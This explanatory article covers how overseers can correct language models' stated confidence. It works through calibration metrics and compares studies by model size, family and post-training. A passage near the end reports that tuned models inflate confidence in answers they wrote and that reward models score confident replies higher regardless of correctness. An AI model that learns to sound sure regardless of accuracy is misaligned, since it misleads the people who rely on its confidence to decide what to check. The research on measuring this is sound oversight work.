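# Should overseers trust a model's confidence differently depending on its size and lineage?

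## What does it mean to correct a model's stated confidence?

Stated confidence is the probability a language model gives that its answer is right, as a number ("90%") or in words ("almost certain"). Research papers often call it verbalized confidence. An overseer, who may be a person or another program, uses it to decide which answers to accept and which to check. Correcting stated confidence means replacing it with an estimate of how often this particular model is right when it states that level of confidence.

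Suppose Models A and B answer the same kind of question, and each states 90% confidence in a thousand answers. Model A is right on 88% of them and Model B on 55%, so A makes about 120 errors and B about 450, a difference that can't be seen from their stated confidence. If a reviewer has time to check 300 answers and splits the checks evenly because the stated confidence is the same, they will find about 86 errors. They would find about 135 if they checked only Model B's answers.

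The case is invented, but real models come close to it. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven small open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered 87.9% correctly and Llama3.2-3B answered 63.5%. (The "7B" means seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and parameter count is the usual measure of size.) Yet every model in the study had a median stated confidence between 0.80 and 1.00.

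### Asking for a number

A sentence or two in the prompt is enough to ask a model for its confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models and asked for each answer as a letter, with a confidence given as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt explained that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip, and 25 a random guess among four options. Software then read the letter and the number from each reply.

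A model's reply sometimes contains no usable confidence to correct. Llama3.2-1B followed the format Shen asked for in only 27.7% of replies, though a more forgiving parser raised the share with a usable confidence to 71.6%. Shen passes unreadable replies to a human, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues score them as random guesses at 25%, because leaving them out would make models that refuse hard questions look better than they are.

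A model's stated confidence depends on the prompt as well as on the model itself. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried several prompts: asking the model to reason first, asking for several guesses with a probability for each, and showing the model its own answer in a new session and asking how likely it was to be correct. On grade-school math problems, simply asking for a confidence mostly produced numbers between 80% and 100%, usually multiples of five, and accuracy at each confidence level was well below the stated number.

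A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every candidate token. Many paid services do not reveal these probabilities, so an overseer can count on having only the text of the reply and may have to ask the model to state its confidence there. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4*, that model returns token probabilities only when its reasoning effort is set to "none", and requesting them at any other setting produces an error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists settings from "low" to "max" but not "none", so if the same rule applies, that model never returns them. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, the company's interface for requests written for OpenAI's software ignores the token-probability option and always leaves the matching field in the reply empty.

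Token probability also measures something slightly different from confidence that a claim is true. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word follows naturally from the last. Token probability also depends on the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and read the token probability of each answer in different contexts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. With that prompt, it ranked right answers above wrong ones somewhat better than stated confidence did, but with the bare question it did much worse. Access to token probabilities would therefore help some overseers, but they would still need to use a fixed procedure and check the probabilities against results.

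### How the practice began

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) were the first to get a model to state well-calibrated confidence in its own answers. They trained GPT-3 further on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label. The label was GPT-3's success rate on that type of question, so if it solved 30% of one type of subtraction question, every answer of that type was labelled "30%". After training on addition and subtraction, the model's stated confidence was still moderately calibrated on unfamiliar types of question. It did better than two methods based on token probabilities on questions with several correct answers, but worse than both on multiplication and division.

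A few weeks later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, took confidence numbers from inside the model. They showed an Anthropic model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and read the probability the model assigned to "True". They also trained an extra output to predict whether the model could answer a given question. They tried having the model write out a percentage, but they saw no major gain in early experiments and set the idea aside as worth returning to.

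Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested how well chat models could state their confidence without extra training. Developers had by then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on the popular chat models, which trains a model toward the answers people prefer and can distort its token probabilities. The researchers asked each model for its best guess and the probability that it was correct. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.024, against 0.078 for probabilities estimated by sampling ten answers to each question. Asking for stated confidence improved calibration less consistently for Llama-2-70B-Chat, and Claude 1 was much weaker at stating its confidence than Claude 2. Tian and colleagues did not explain why GPT, Claude and Llama models differed so much in this skill.

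### The measures, worked on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions with the results below. Let $p_i$ be the model's stated confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.90 | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.90 | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.90 | wrong | 0.81 |
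| 5 | 0.80 | right | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.80 | wrong | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.80 | wrong | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.60 | wrong | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.60 | wrong | 0.36 |

**Calibration** is agreement between stated confidence and success rate. Perfect calibration means that for every level $c$,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p = c) = c.$$

This model's accuracy is lower than its stated confidence at all three levels. It is right on three of four answers at 0.90, two of four at 0.80 and none of two at 0.60.

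**Expected calibration error (ECE)** averages those misses. It sorts the $n$ answers into groups of similar confidence and weights each group's gap by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(b)$ their average confidence. The gaps are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.60, so ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.30.

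ECE depends on how the answers are grouped, because overconfidence and underconfidence inside one group cancel out. Shen uses ten groups of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten with equal numbers of answers, so ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report the plain average of $p_i - y_i$, whose sign shows the direction of the error. In the table it is +0.30, which indicates overconfidence.

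**The Brier score** needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

The last column of the table adds up to 2.92, which gives a Brier score of 0.292. Lower is better, and stating 50% for every answer would have scored 0.25. The Brier score also rewards honesty, because if the true chance of being right is $q$, a stated confidence of $p$ scores $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$ on average, which is lowest when $p = q$.

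**Discrimination** concerns the ranking alone, meaning whether right answers carry more confidence than wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. The usual measure is **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It compares every right answer with every wrong one and counts a tie as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\ \sum_{j\,\text{wrong}} \Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr).$$

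Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. With five of each, there are 25 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer's confidence is higher in 16 pairs, the same in 7 and lower in 2. Ties count as half, so AUROC is 19.5/25 = 0.78, compared with 0.5 for chance.

**Coverage and risk** describe what happens when the overseer sets a threshold $\tau$ and accepts every answer at or above it:

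$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : p_i \ge \tau\}}{n}, \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : p_i \ge \tau,\ y_i = 0\}}{\#\{i : p_i \ge \tau\}}.$$

A threshold of 0.90 accepts four answers, one of them wrong, so coverage is 40% and risk is 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 doubles coverage to 80% and raises risk to 37.5%. Accepting every answer raises risk to 50%.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence does not discriminate between right and wrong answers at all. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. Its ECE is almost zero, but its AUROC is exactly 0.5 because every pair is a tie, and an overseer can only accept all the answers, 70% of them wrong, or reject them all. Its Brier score is 0.21, better than the 0.292 of the model in the table, even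 though the table's confidence scores help a reviewer choose what to check and the constant 30% does not. Among the models Shen tested, Gemma3-12B comes close to this on the science questions, though with much higher accuracy. It answered 89.2% of them correctly with an ECE of 0.068 and an AUROC of 0.509, so its confidence gave a fair idea of the overall error rate but almost no indication of which answers were wrong.

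### Correction curves

A correction curve is a function $g$ that takes a stated confidence and returns an estimated probability of being right. Fitting one requires a calibration set, a collection of the model's answers already marked right or wrong. The curve must then be tested on other answers. Shen, for instance, fitted a curve on 200 science questions and tested it on another 1,271.

The crudest correction curve for the ten answers replaces each confidence level with its observed success rate, so 0.90 becomes 0.75, 0.80 becomes 0.50 and 0.60 becomes 0. On these same ten answers, ECE falls to zero and the Brier score drops from 0.292 to 0.175. AUROC stays at 0.78 because the answers keep their order. The reviewer still has the same three choices of coverage and risk, but the labels now match the observed success rates, so the four answers previously labeled 90% are labeled 75%. Ten answers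 are too few to support a curve for deployment, and practical methods fit a smoother function to far more data.

Tian and colleagues tried an early version of this when they also let models express confidence in phrases such as "likely" or "almost certain". They first used a survey of 123 people to assign a probability to each phrase, then replaced those values with each model's own success rate for the phrase on a set of graded questions. For Llama-2-70B-Chat on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, calibration error fell from 0.376 to 0.047. For GPT-4 on trivia, the survey values already matched the model's success rates closely, and replacing them didn't help (the error went from 0.051 to 0.056).

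### Size, descent and training

Written out in full, the curve an overseer wants carries the model as a condition:

$$g_m(c) = \Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{stated confidence } c,\ \text{model } m).$$

Marking answers takes time and money, and a deployer (whoever runs the service and sets its rules) may use many models and replace them often. This makes it tempting to reuse a curve from a similar model, which could mean one similar in size, descent or training.

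Size is the parameter count. A deployer who conditions on size alone would use one correction curve for small models and another for large ones, regardless of who made them.

Descent covers both a model's family and its lineage. A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name, usually in several sizes, such as Qwen2.5 or Llama 3. Lineage is broader and includes a model's base model, its earlier versions and any model whose outputs went into its training data. Vicuna, one of the models Xiong and colleagues tested, was made by training Meta's LLaMA on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so its lineage includes models from two companies, though you couldn't tell that from its name.

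Training here means the sequence of stages that produced the model: pretraining on a large body of text, then instruction tuning on examples of good replies, then usually reinforcement learning. Two models can have the same size and base and differ only in the later stages, as Llama-2-70B and its chat version do. Tian and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback had generally made the chat version's token probabilities less well calibrated.

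Studies can separate the three factors only if suitable models have been released. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) could vary one factor at a time with Qwen3, whose makers trained sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters under similar conditions. The series comes with and without the later training stages, and with a reasoning mode that users can switch on. By contrast, the Llama models in Shen's study come from release 3.2 at one and three billion parameters and from release 3.1 at eight billion, so the step from three to eight billion changes the version along with the size.

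Settings can matter even when the model stays the same. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort and measured Brier scores of 0.117 at the standard level, 0.121 at high and 0.141 at low. Scores at the low level varied by about 0.016 between runs, so the difference is suggestive at best, but it is still a reason to record the settings along with the curve.

Borrowing works well only if the models in the pool resemble one another. A pooled curve averages its members' curves, weighted by how many answers each contributes at a given confidence. If Models A and B shared one, a stated confidence of 90% would be corrected to 71.5%, which is 16.5 points too low for Model A and 16.5 points too high for Model B.

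## Does stated confidence become more accurate as models get larger?

In most published comparisons, a larger model's stated confidence is closer to its success rate than a smaller model's. This is mostly because larger models state much the same confidence as small ones but get more questions right, which brings their success rate up toward that confidence. A deployer who uses one correction curve for small models and another for large ones is therefore using size as a rough stand-in for accuracy.

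### A nearly fixed level of confidence

Shen's August 2026 study shows this most directly. Shen tested eleven models from three families: five sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), three of Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion) and three of Gemma 3 (1 to 12 billion). Each model answered 1,471 ARC-Challenge science questions and 817 TruthfulQA questions, for a total of 25,168 answers, and gave a whole-number confidence with each. The models ran on one laptop and were quantized, meaning their parameters were stored at lower precision. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA listed the right option first in every question, so a model that always picked the first letter would have scored 100%. Shen noticed this before the test and shuffled the options.

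Accuracy rose with size in every family, but median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 on both sets of questions. Calibration improved, in Shen's words, "because accuracy climbs toward a fixed confidence level".

The arithmetic is simple if a model states the same confidence $q$ on every answer and is right on a share $a$ of them. All its answers then fall into one group, and

$$\text{ECE} = |q - a|.$$

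A model that always states 0.9 confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.50 at 40% accuracy, 0.30 at 60% and 0.05 at 85%. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Brier score behaves similarly. For constant confidence $q$ and accuracy $a$, it equals $q^2 + a(1-2q)$, which at $q = 0.9$ falls from 0.49 at 40% accuracy to 0.13 at 85%.

They also show that confidence need not be constant for this to happen. Suppose it averages $\mu_1$ on right answers and $\mu_0$ on wrong ones, and the model is overconfident in every group. Then

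$$\text{ECE} = \mu_0 - a(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0).$$

With averages of 0.95 and 0.85, ECE falls from 0.49 at 40% accuracy to 0.085 at 85%.

The Qwen2.5 results on the science questions follow the constant-confidence rule fairly closely. The last column below gives the ECE each model would have had if its stated confidence had always been 0.9.

| Qwen2.5 size | Accuracy | Measured ECE | ECE if always 0.9 |
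|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.563 |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.235 |
| 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.150 |
| 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.021 |
| 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.018 |

The rule fits worst at 3B. The 3B model's accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher than the 1.5B model's, yet its ECE was also slightly higher. If the 3B model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence must have been about 0.98. So the "fixed" confidence level is only approximately fixed, and it can shift enough between two sizes to cancel the effect of higher accuracy on ECE.

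A single model's calibration can also vary between question sets. Qwen2.5-7B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.043 on the science questions but 0.211 on TruthfulQA, where its accuracy was 69.2%.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports the same pattern in instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they were right or wrong.

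### Above 14 billion parameters

Shen's largest model has 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Tao and colleagues, in May 2025, tested 80 models of 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 academic questions with up to ten options each. Their prompt asked for a short step-by-step analysis, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. They dropped the replies their software could not read, 17% on average, so the accuracies below are for readable replies only. These are the Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off:

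| Qwen3 size | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 24.8% | 0.663 | 0.911 | 0.526 |
| 1.7B | 39.9% | 0.499 | 0.898 | 0.584 |
| 4B | 52.9% | 0.370 | 0.899 | 0.691 |
| 8B | 58.7% | 0.320 | 0.907 | 0.712 |
| 14B | 63.2% | 0.266 | 0.898 | 0.704 |
| 32B | 69.7% | 0.228 | 0.925 | 0.689 |

The fourth column checks Shen's explanation against another model family and different questions. If a model is overconfident in every group, its ECE equals its average stated confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives the average confidence. This sum stays between 0.90 and 0.93 at every size, although the largest model has more than fifty times as many parameters as the smallest.

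The gains also level off. ECE fell by 0.293 between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, but by only 0.142 with a further eightfold increase to 32 billion. AUROC stopped rising at 8 billion. The smallest models' confidence was nearly useless for ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.526 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.513 for Gemma 3 1B.

Other families may level off later. Llama 3.1 was still improving at its largest size. Its ECE fell from 0.361 at 8 billion parameters to 0.282 at 70 billion and 0.165 at 405 billion, while its AUROC rose from 0.599 to 0.638 and then 0.712.

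These results are a year and a half old, and the commercial models in the study, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now have successors. In the 2026 tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, larger models had lower (better) Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, but GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and GPT-5 Nano (0.133) came close to GPT-5 (0.117). Models often state nearly constant confidence, but some newer ones don't. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, used the whole confidence scale in the same tests.

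### Size and ranking

A constant 0.9 can become well calibrated as accuracy rises, but it still ranks nothing, so size may help calibration without helping discrimination.

In Shen's study, stated confidence was a weak guide to which answers were correct at every model size. Models below 2 billion parameters had AUROCs between 0.477 and 0.531, and the best result among the larger models was 0.655, for Qwen2.5-14B on the science questions.

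AUROC didn't rise with size in every family on those questions. It rose from 0.522 to 0.655 across the Qwen2.5 models but stayed at 0.53 to 0.54 for all three Llama models. In Gemma 3, it rose from 0.516 at 1 billion parameters to 0.544 at 4 billion, then fell to the 0.509 already reported for Gemma3-12B, while accuracy rose from 25.5% at 1 billion to 89.2% at 12 billion. The 12B model made only about 137 mistakes, so its AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.05 either way. It reached 0.640 on TruthfulQA, so its confidence does help separate right answers from wrong ones on some questions.

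Studies disagree about how closely a model's accuracy is tied to how well its token probabilities rank correct answers above wrong ones. Grimbly found that AUROC, which measures this ranking, rose with accuracy along a single curve across models and languages, including Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. That would mean that increasing a model's size improves the ranking mainly where it also raises accuracy.

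*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compared four models of nearly equal size, 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 224,000 answers to factual questions. On the trivia questions, knowing the model's confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right for the base version of Llama-3-8B, and 15% for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma's answers were the most accurate of the four models, and the Llama base model's were the least accurate.

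The two results are compatible. Grimbly's curve runs from near-chance accuracy to above 80%, while Cacioli's models all score between 48% and 63%, a range narrow enough for other differences between models to outweigh differences in accuracy. Four models are also too few to establish a relationship with accuracy. Earlier versions of Cacioli's paper reported a perfect inverse relationship, but it disappeared after Cacioli found that the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's.

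### Does size matter once accuracy is known?

One simple test is to compare models that differ in size but are about equally accurate. Three of Shen's models answered between 41% and 43% of TruthfulQA questions correctly. The largest, Gemma3-4B, was the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 0.541, compared with 0.425 for Llama3.2-3B and 0.412 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The results of Tao and colleagues include an even closer match between a small model and a large one. Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning on reached 69.5% accuracy, an ECE of 0.249 and an AUROC of 0.686. Qwen3-32B with reasoning off reached 69.7% accuracy, an ECE of 0.228 and an AUROC of 0.689. The larger model's confidence was hardly any better, although it has about nineteen times as many parameters.

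Yang and colleagues compared a small and a large model from each of three families on five sets of questions. One of their methods reweights the larger model's answers so that its accuracy equals the smaller model's. On trivia questions, for example, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41.4% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 71.7%, so each right answer from the 72B model gets a weight of 41.4/71.7, or 0.58, and each wrong answer a weight of 58.6/28.3, or 2.07. Before reweighting, the 72B model looked better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206 against the 7B model's 0.328. After reweighting, its ECE was 0.400, worse than the 7B model's.

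A second method keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. On those questions, the two Qwen models were nearly equal, at 0.276 for the larger and 0.270 for the smaller. For Llama 3.1 on the same trivia set, reweighting reduced the 70B model's advantage over the 8B model from 0.110 to 0.004.

The pattern also appears on questions without a single right answer. On programming problems scored by the share of tests passed, Qwen2.5-72B had a lower ECE than Qwen2.5-7B before the adjustment but a higher one afterwards, under both methods.

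Larger models kept some of their advantages. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level science questions, Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.504 after reweighting, compared with 0.637 for the 8B model.

Across the three families, reweighting reversed the ranking by ECE of stated confidence in eight of fifteen cases (53%). Yang and colleagues found 265 reversals in 720 comparisons across all methods, measures and types of confidence, including comparisons between reasoning modes. Only 122 of those reversals held in at least 95% of 2,000 resamples of the questions, so the 53% figure needs some caution. The evidence that accuracy explains much of the larger models' advantage is therefore stronger than the evidence that smaller models are better calibrated.

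There is also a problem with the adjusted figures for the third family, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so they can't show whether the 120B model's lead over the 20B model on trivia survives at equal accuracy. The reweighted ECE is given as 0.170 for the 120B model and 0.311 for the 20B model, but reweighting should have left the less accurate 20B model at its original 0.250. The published adjusted figures for both models match those from a different comparison, of each model with itself at lower reasoning effort.

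A larger model may still deserve more trust when it states 90% confidence, because it is right more often. But the adjusted comparisons suggest that a deployer who already knows each model's accuracy on the relevant questions gains little from knowing its size.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how far to trust a model's confidence either, because models with similar accuracy can express different levels of confidence. In tests by Tao and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was right 79.1% of the time and Grok-3 77.4%, but their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.176 and 0.081. GPT-4.1's confidence therefore needed the larger correction, despite its slightly higher accuracy.

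Tao and colleagues argue that reliable confidence is more than a by-product of accuracy, and their main example is Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode. In the text, they give its accuracy as a moderate 67% and praise its calibration. In their full results, its accuracy is 88.0% and its ECE is 0.025. At 88% accuracy, a model with an average confidence of about 0.9 would be well calibrated anyway. The lower figure may count unreadable replies as wrong. The comparison of GPT-4.1 with Grok-3 supports their argument better.

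### When the provider does not publish the size

Many commercial providers don't publish parameter counts. Names such as "Mini" and "Nano" indicate relative size within one generation of a company's models, but they can't be used to compare sizes across companies.

Even a published parameter count can be ambiguous, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters. Tao and colleagues reported an accuracy of 66.2% and an ECE of 0.264 for it, much closer to the ordinary 32B model than to the 4B one. The total count was the better guide in this case, but one model isn't enough to show that this holds generally.

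Models of similar size can also differ in accuracy. On Shen's science questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 87.9% right and Llama3.1-8B got 75.8%. A single curve for models of about 8 billion parameters would ignore this 12-point difference.

A deployer who can mark some of a model's answers therefore loses little by not knowing its parameter count. With 200 marked answers, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The questions need to resemble those the service will receive, because the same model's accuracy can differ by almost 20 points between two sets. If a model states 90% confidence in nearly every answer, replacing that figure with its measured accuracy makes most of the needed correction.

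## Do related models share a pattern of overconfidence?

Related models share some confidence habits, but a family name is a poor guide to the gap between a particular model's stated confidence and its success rate. When a model states about 90% confidence in every answer, measuring its accuracy fixes most of the error. That measurement doesn't show whether the next model will also state 90% every time, or 65%, or a lower figure for hard questions than for easy ones. A deployer might hope to predict this from the next model's relatives, which include its siblings under the same name, its parent, and the model whose outputs it learned from.

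### Three commercial families on one test

The test that ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026 has 15 entries from the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families. It contains 50 questions of each of four kinds: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, recall of particular words from well-known books, and questions that only someone who was there could answer, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers kept the questions private so that no model could have trained on them, and ran every model three times. Five of the 15 entries did worse than the average Brier score of 0.1875 that a model would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence.

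| Family | Entries | Average Brier score | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 0.129 | 0.117 (standard effort) | 0.141 (low effort) |
| Claude | 6 | 0.170 | 0.103 (Opus 4.6) | 0.251 (Sonnet 4) |
| Gemini | 4 | 0.228 | 0.103 (3.1 Pro Preview) | 0.367 (3.1 Flash-Lite) |

The family averages differ by up to 0.10, but scores differ by up to 0.15 among the Claude models and 0.26 among the Gemini models. Within Gemini 3.1, Pro tied for the best score in the study and Flash-Lite had the worst by a wide margin.

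Some of the gap in Brier scores between these two reflects accuracy, which was 82.7% for Pro and 55.3% for Flash-Lite. If each had stated its own accuracy as its confidence on every question, their scores would have been 0.143 and 0.247, a difference of 0.10. The other 0.16 comes from how they used the confidence scale. Pro scored better than it would have with that constant confidence, while Flash-Lite scored much worse. Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and the answers with high confidence were often wrong.

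Entries from the same family still have somewhat similar scores. Family accounts for 31% of the variance in Brier scores across the fifteen entries and 47% of the variance in expected calibration error (ECE), while random groups of the same sizes would account for about 14% on average. Much of this comes from the five GPT-5 entries, whose ECEs all fall between 0.067 and 0.091. But three of those five are one model at different levels of reasoning effort, so their scores should be similar.

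Refusing to answer seems to run in model families more than overconfidence does. Most refusals came from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models, which often declined to reproduce words from copyrighted books. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time. The Claude and Gemini 3.1 models almost never refused, so the pattern did not persist across Gemini versions.

### Equal accuracy, unequal confidence

Comparing models of similar accuracy removes most of the effect of accuracy, which dominated the comparisons by size. Four models in the same test answered 69% to 71% of questions correctly. Their ECEs were 0.083 for GPT-5 Nano, 0.096 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.110 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two Sonnet models had similar ECEs, as we would expect if related models were similarly calibrated. But the ECEs of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were further apart, at 0.141 and 0.069, although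 their accuracies were 74.5% and 76.0%.

The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* shows a larger contrast. The exam has 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, and a question qualified only if several of the leading models of the time failed to answer it correctly. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy and a calibration error based on its stated confidence. The second-place model has an accuracy of 46.50% and a calibration error of 20, while the third-place model has an accuracy of 46.44% and a calibration error of 51. Both accuracies are uncertain by about two points.

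Those errors are not ECEs. Scale Labs reports a root-mean-square error, which squares the gap in each group of answers before averaging and then takes the square root:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr)^2}.$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so this figure is never smaller than the ECE for the same groups. For the ten answers in the earlier example, whose groups had gaps of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.60, it is 0.34, while the ECE is 0.30. The leaderboard multiplies the result by 100.

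A model's RMS error can't be smaller than the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy, so it also limits how high the average confidence can be. The model with an error of 20 therefore stated at most about 66.5% confidence on average. The other model would get its error of 51 by stating about 97% confidence on every question. An overseer who accepted answers above 80% confidence would treat these two models very differently, though they are right equally often.

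The pair is not an isolated case. The seven entries with accuracies between 18% and 22% have errors ranging from 34 to 72. Accuracy does matter over a wider range, since all 22 entries with accuracies below 10% have errors between 69 and 89. However, these comparisons between individual models don't show what causes the differences, though training is the obvious candidate.

### Pretraining and instruction tuning

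Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token and, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities. A base model, which has had only this training, therefore tends to have well-calibrated token probabilities. But nothing in pretraining calibrates the percentages it writes. When a base model completes the phrase "Confidence:", it predicts the number that would probably appear there in a text, and people who write such numbers are often overconfident.

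Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured both kinds of confidence before and after instruction tuning. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They scored the model's confidence in all four options, not just the one it would have chosen. The tuned models in this table answered in the usual chat format.

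| Model | Token ECE, base | Token ECE, tuned | Stated ECE, base | Stated ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.348 | 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.173 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.454 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.404 | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.456 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.521 | 0.677 |

Calibration got worse in every row, on both measures. The average expected calibration error (ECE) of stated percentages rose from 0.39 to 0.61. Gemma 3 4B's ECE of 0.713 implies an average stated confidence of about 96% in options that are right only one time in four.

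Tuning alone raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities by 13.1 percentage points on average, and putting the question in chat format added only another 2.7. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 points.

One reason for the inflated numbers is that a tuned model states higher confidence in an answer it appears to have written. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in the model's turn of the conversation and in the user's turn, and stated confidence was 18 points higher on average in the model's turn. The difference was smaller in the two Llama models (8 points and 1.5 points) than in the Qwen and Gemma models (12 to 35 points). Moving the answer to the user's turn before asking for confidence reduced overconfidence without retraining.

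Learning from human feedback probably contributes too. In this stage, a second model, called a reward model, learns which replies people prefer and then scores the first model's replies. Leng and colleagues (2025), whose work Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarize, found that reward models often score confident replies higher whether or not they are correct, so a model trained on those scores learns to sound sure. Xiao and colleagues (2025) point to a different mechanism, in which training toward preferred answers lowers the probability of alternatives that might be right. The table above can't cleanly test either explanation, because the tuned versions went through instruction tuning and preference training together.

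### Does training after pretraining help or hurt?

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is the best-known early evidence that post-training hurts calibration. The pretrained model's token probabilities matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, and post-training made the match worse. Tao and colleagues found the opposite in 2025 when they compared Qwen3 base models with the tuned versions. At every size, tuning lowered calibration error (ECE) and raised AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This held for stated percentages, token probabilities and hedging words such as "probably".

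Qwen3 models appear in both recent studies and get worse in one and better in the other, so model choice can't explain the disagreement. The studies also scored different things. Tao and colleagues scored only the answer the model gave, so a model could improve its ECE by getting more questions right while stating the same confidence as before. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored all four options, exactly a quarter of which are right regardless of the model's accuracy, so their measure fully reflects the overconfidence of a model that endorses every option.

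Another difference is that Tao and colleagues dropped unreadable replies, which probably removed more replies from base models than from tuned ones. Their token measure also averaged over every word of the reply, including the reasoning, while the other study used the probability of a single answer letter.

Choices of this kind can reverse a result. In a May 2026 study by Kim and Kang, stated confidence beat token probabilities by an average of 0.134 AUROC, but trailed them by 0.055 when only the prompt used to read the token probabilities changed. The better measure clearly changed in 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set by AUROC, and also in 8 by ECE. The shift was weaker in base models, where it was statistically clear for ECE in 11 combinations, compared with 19 for tuned models, so tuning may make token probabilities more dependent on the surrounding wording.

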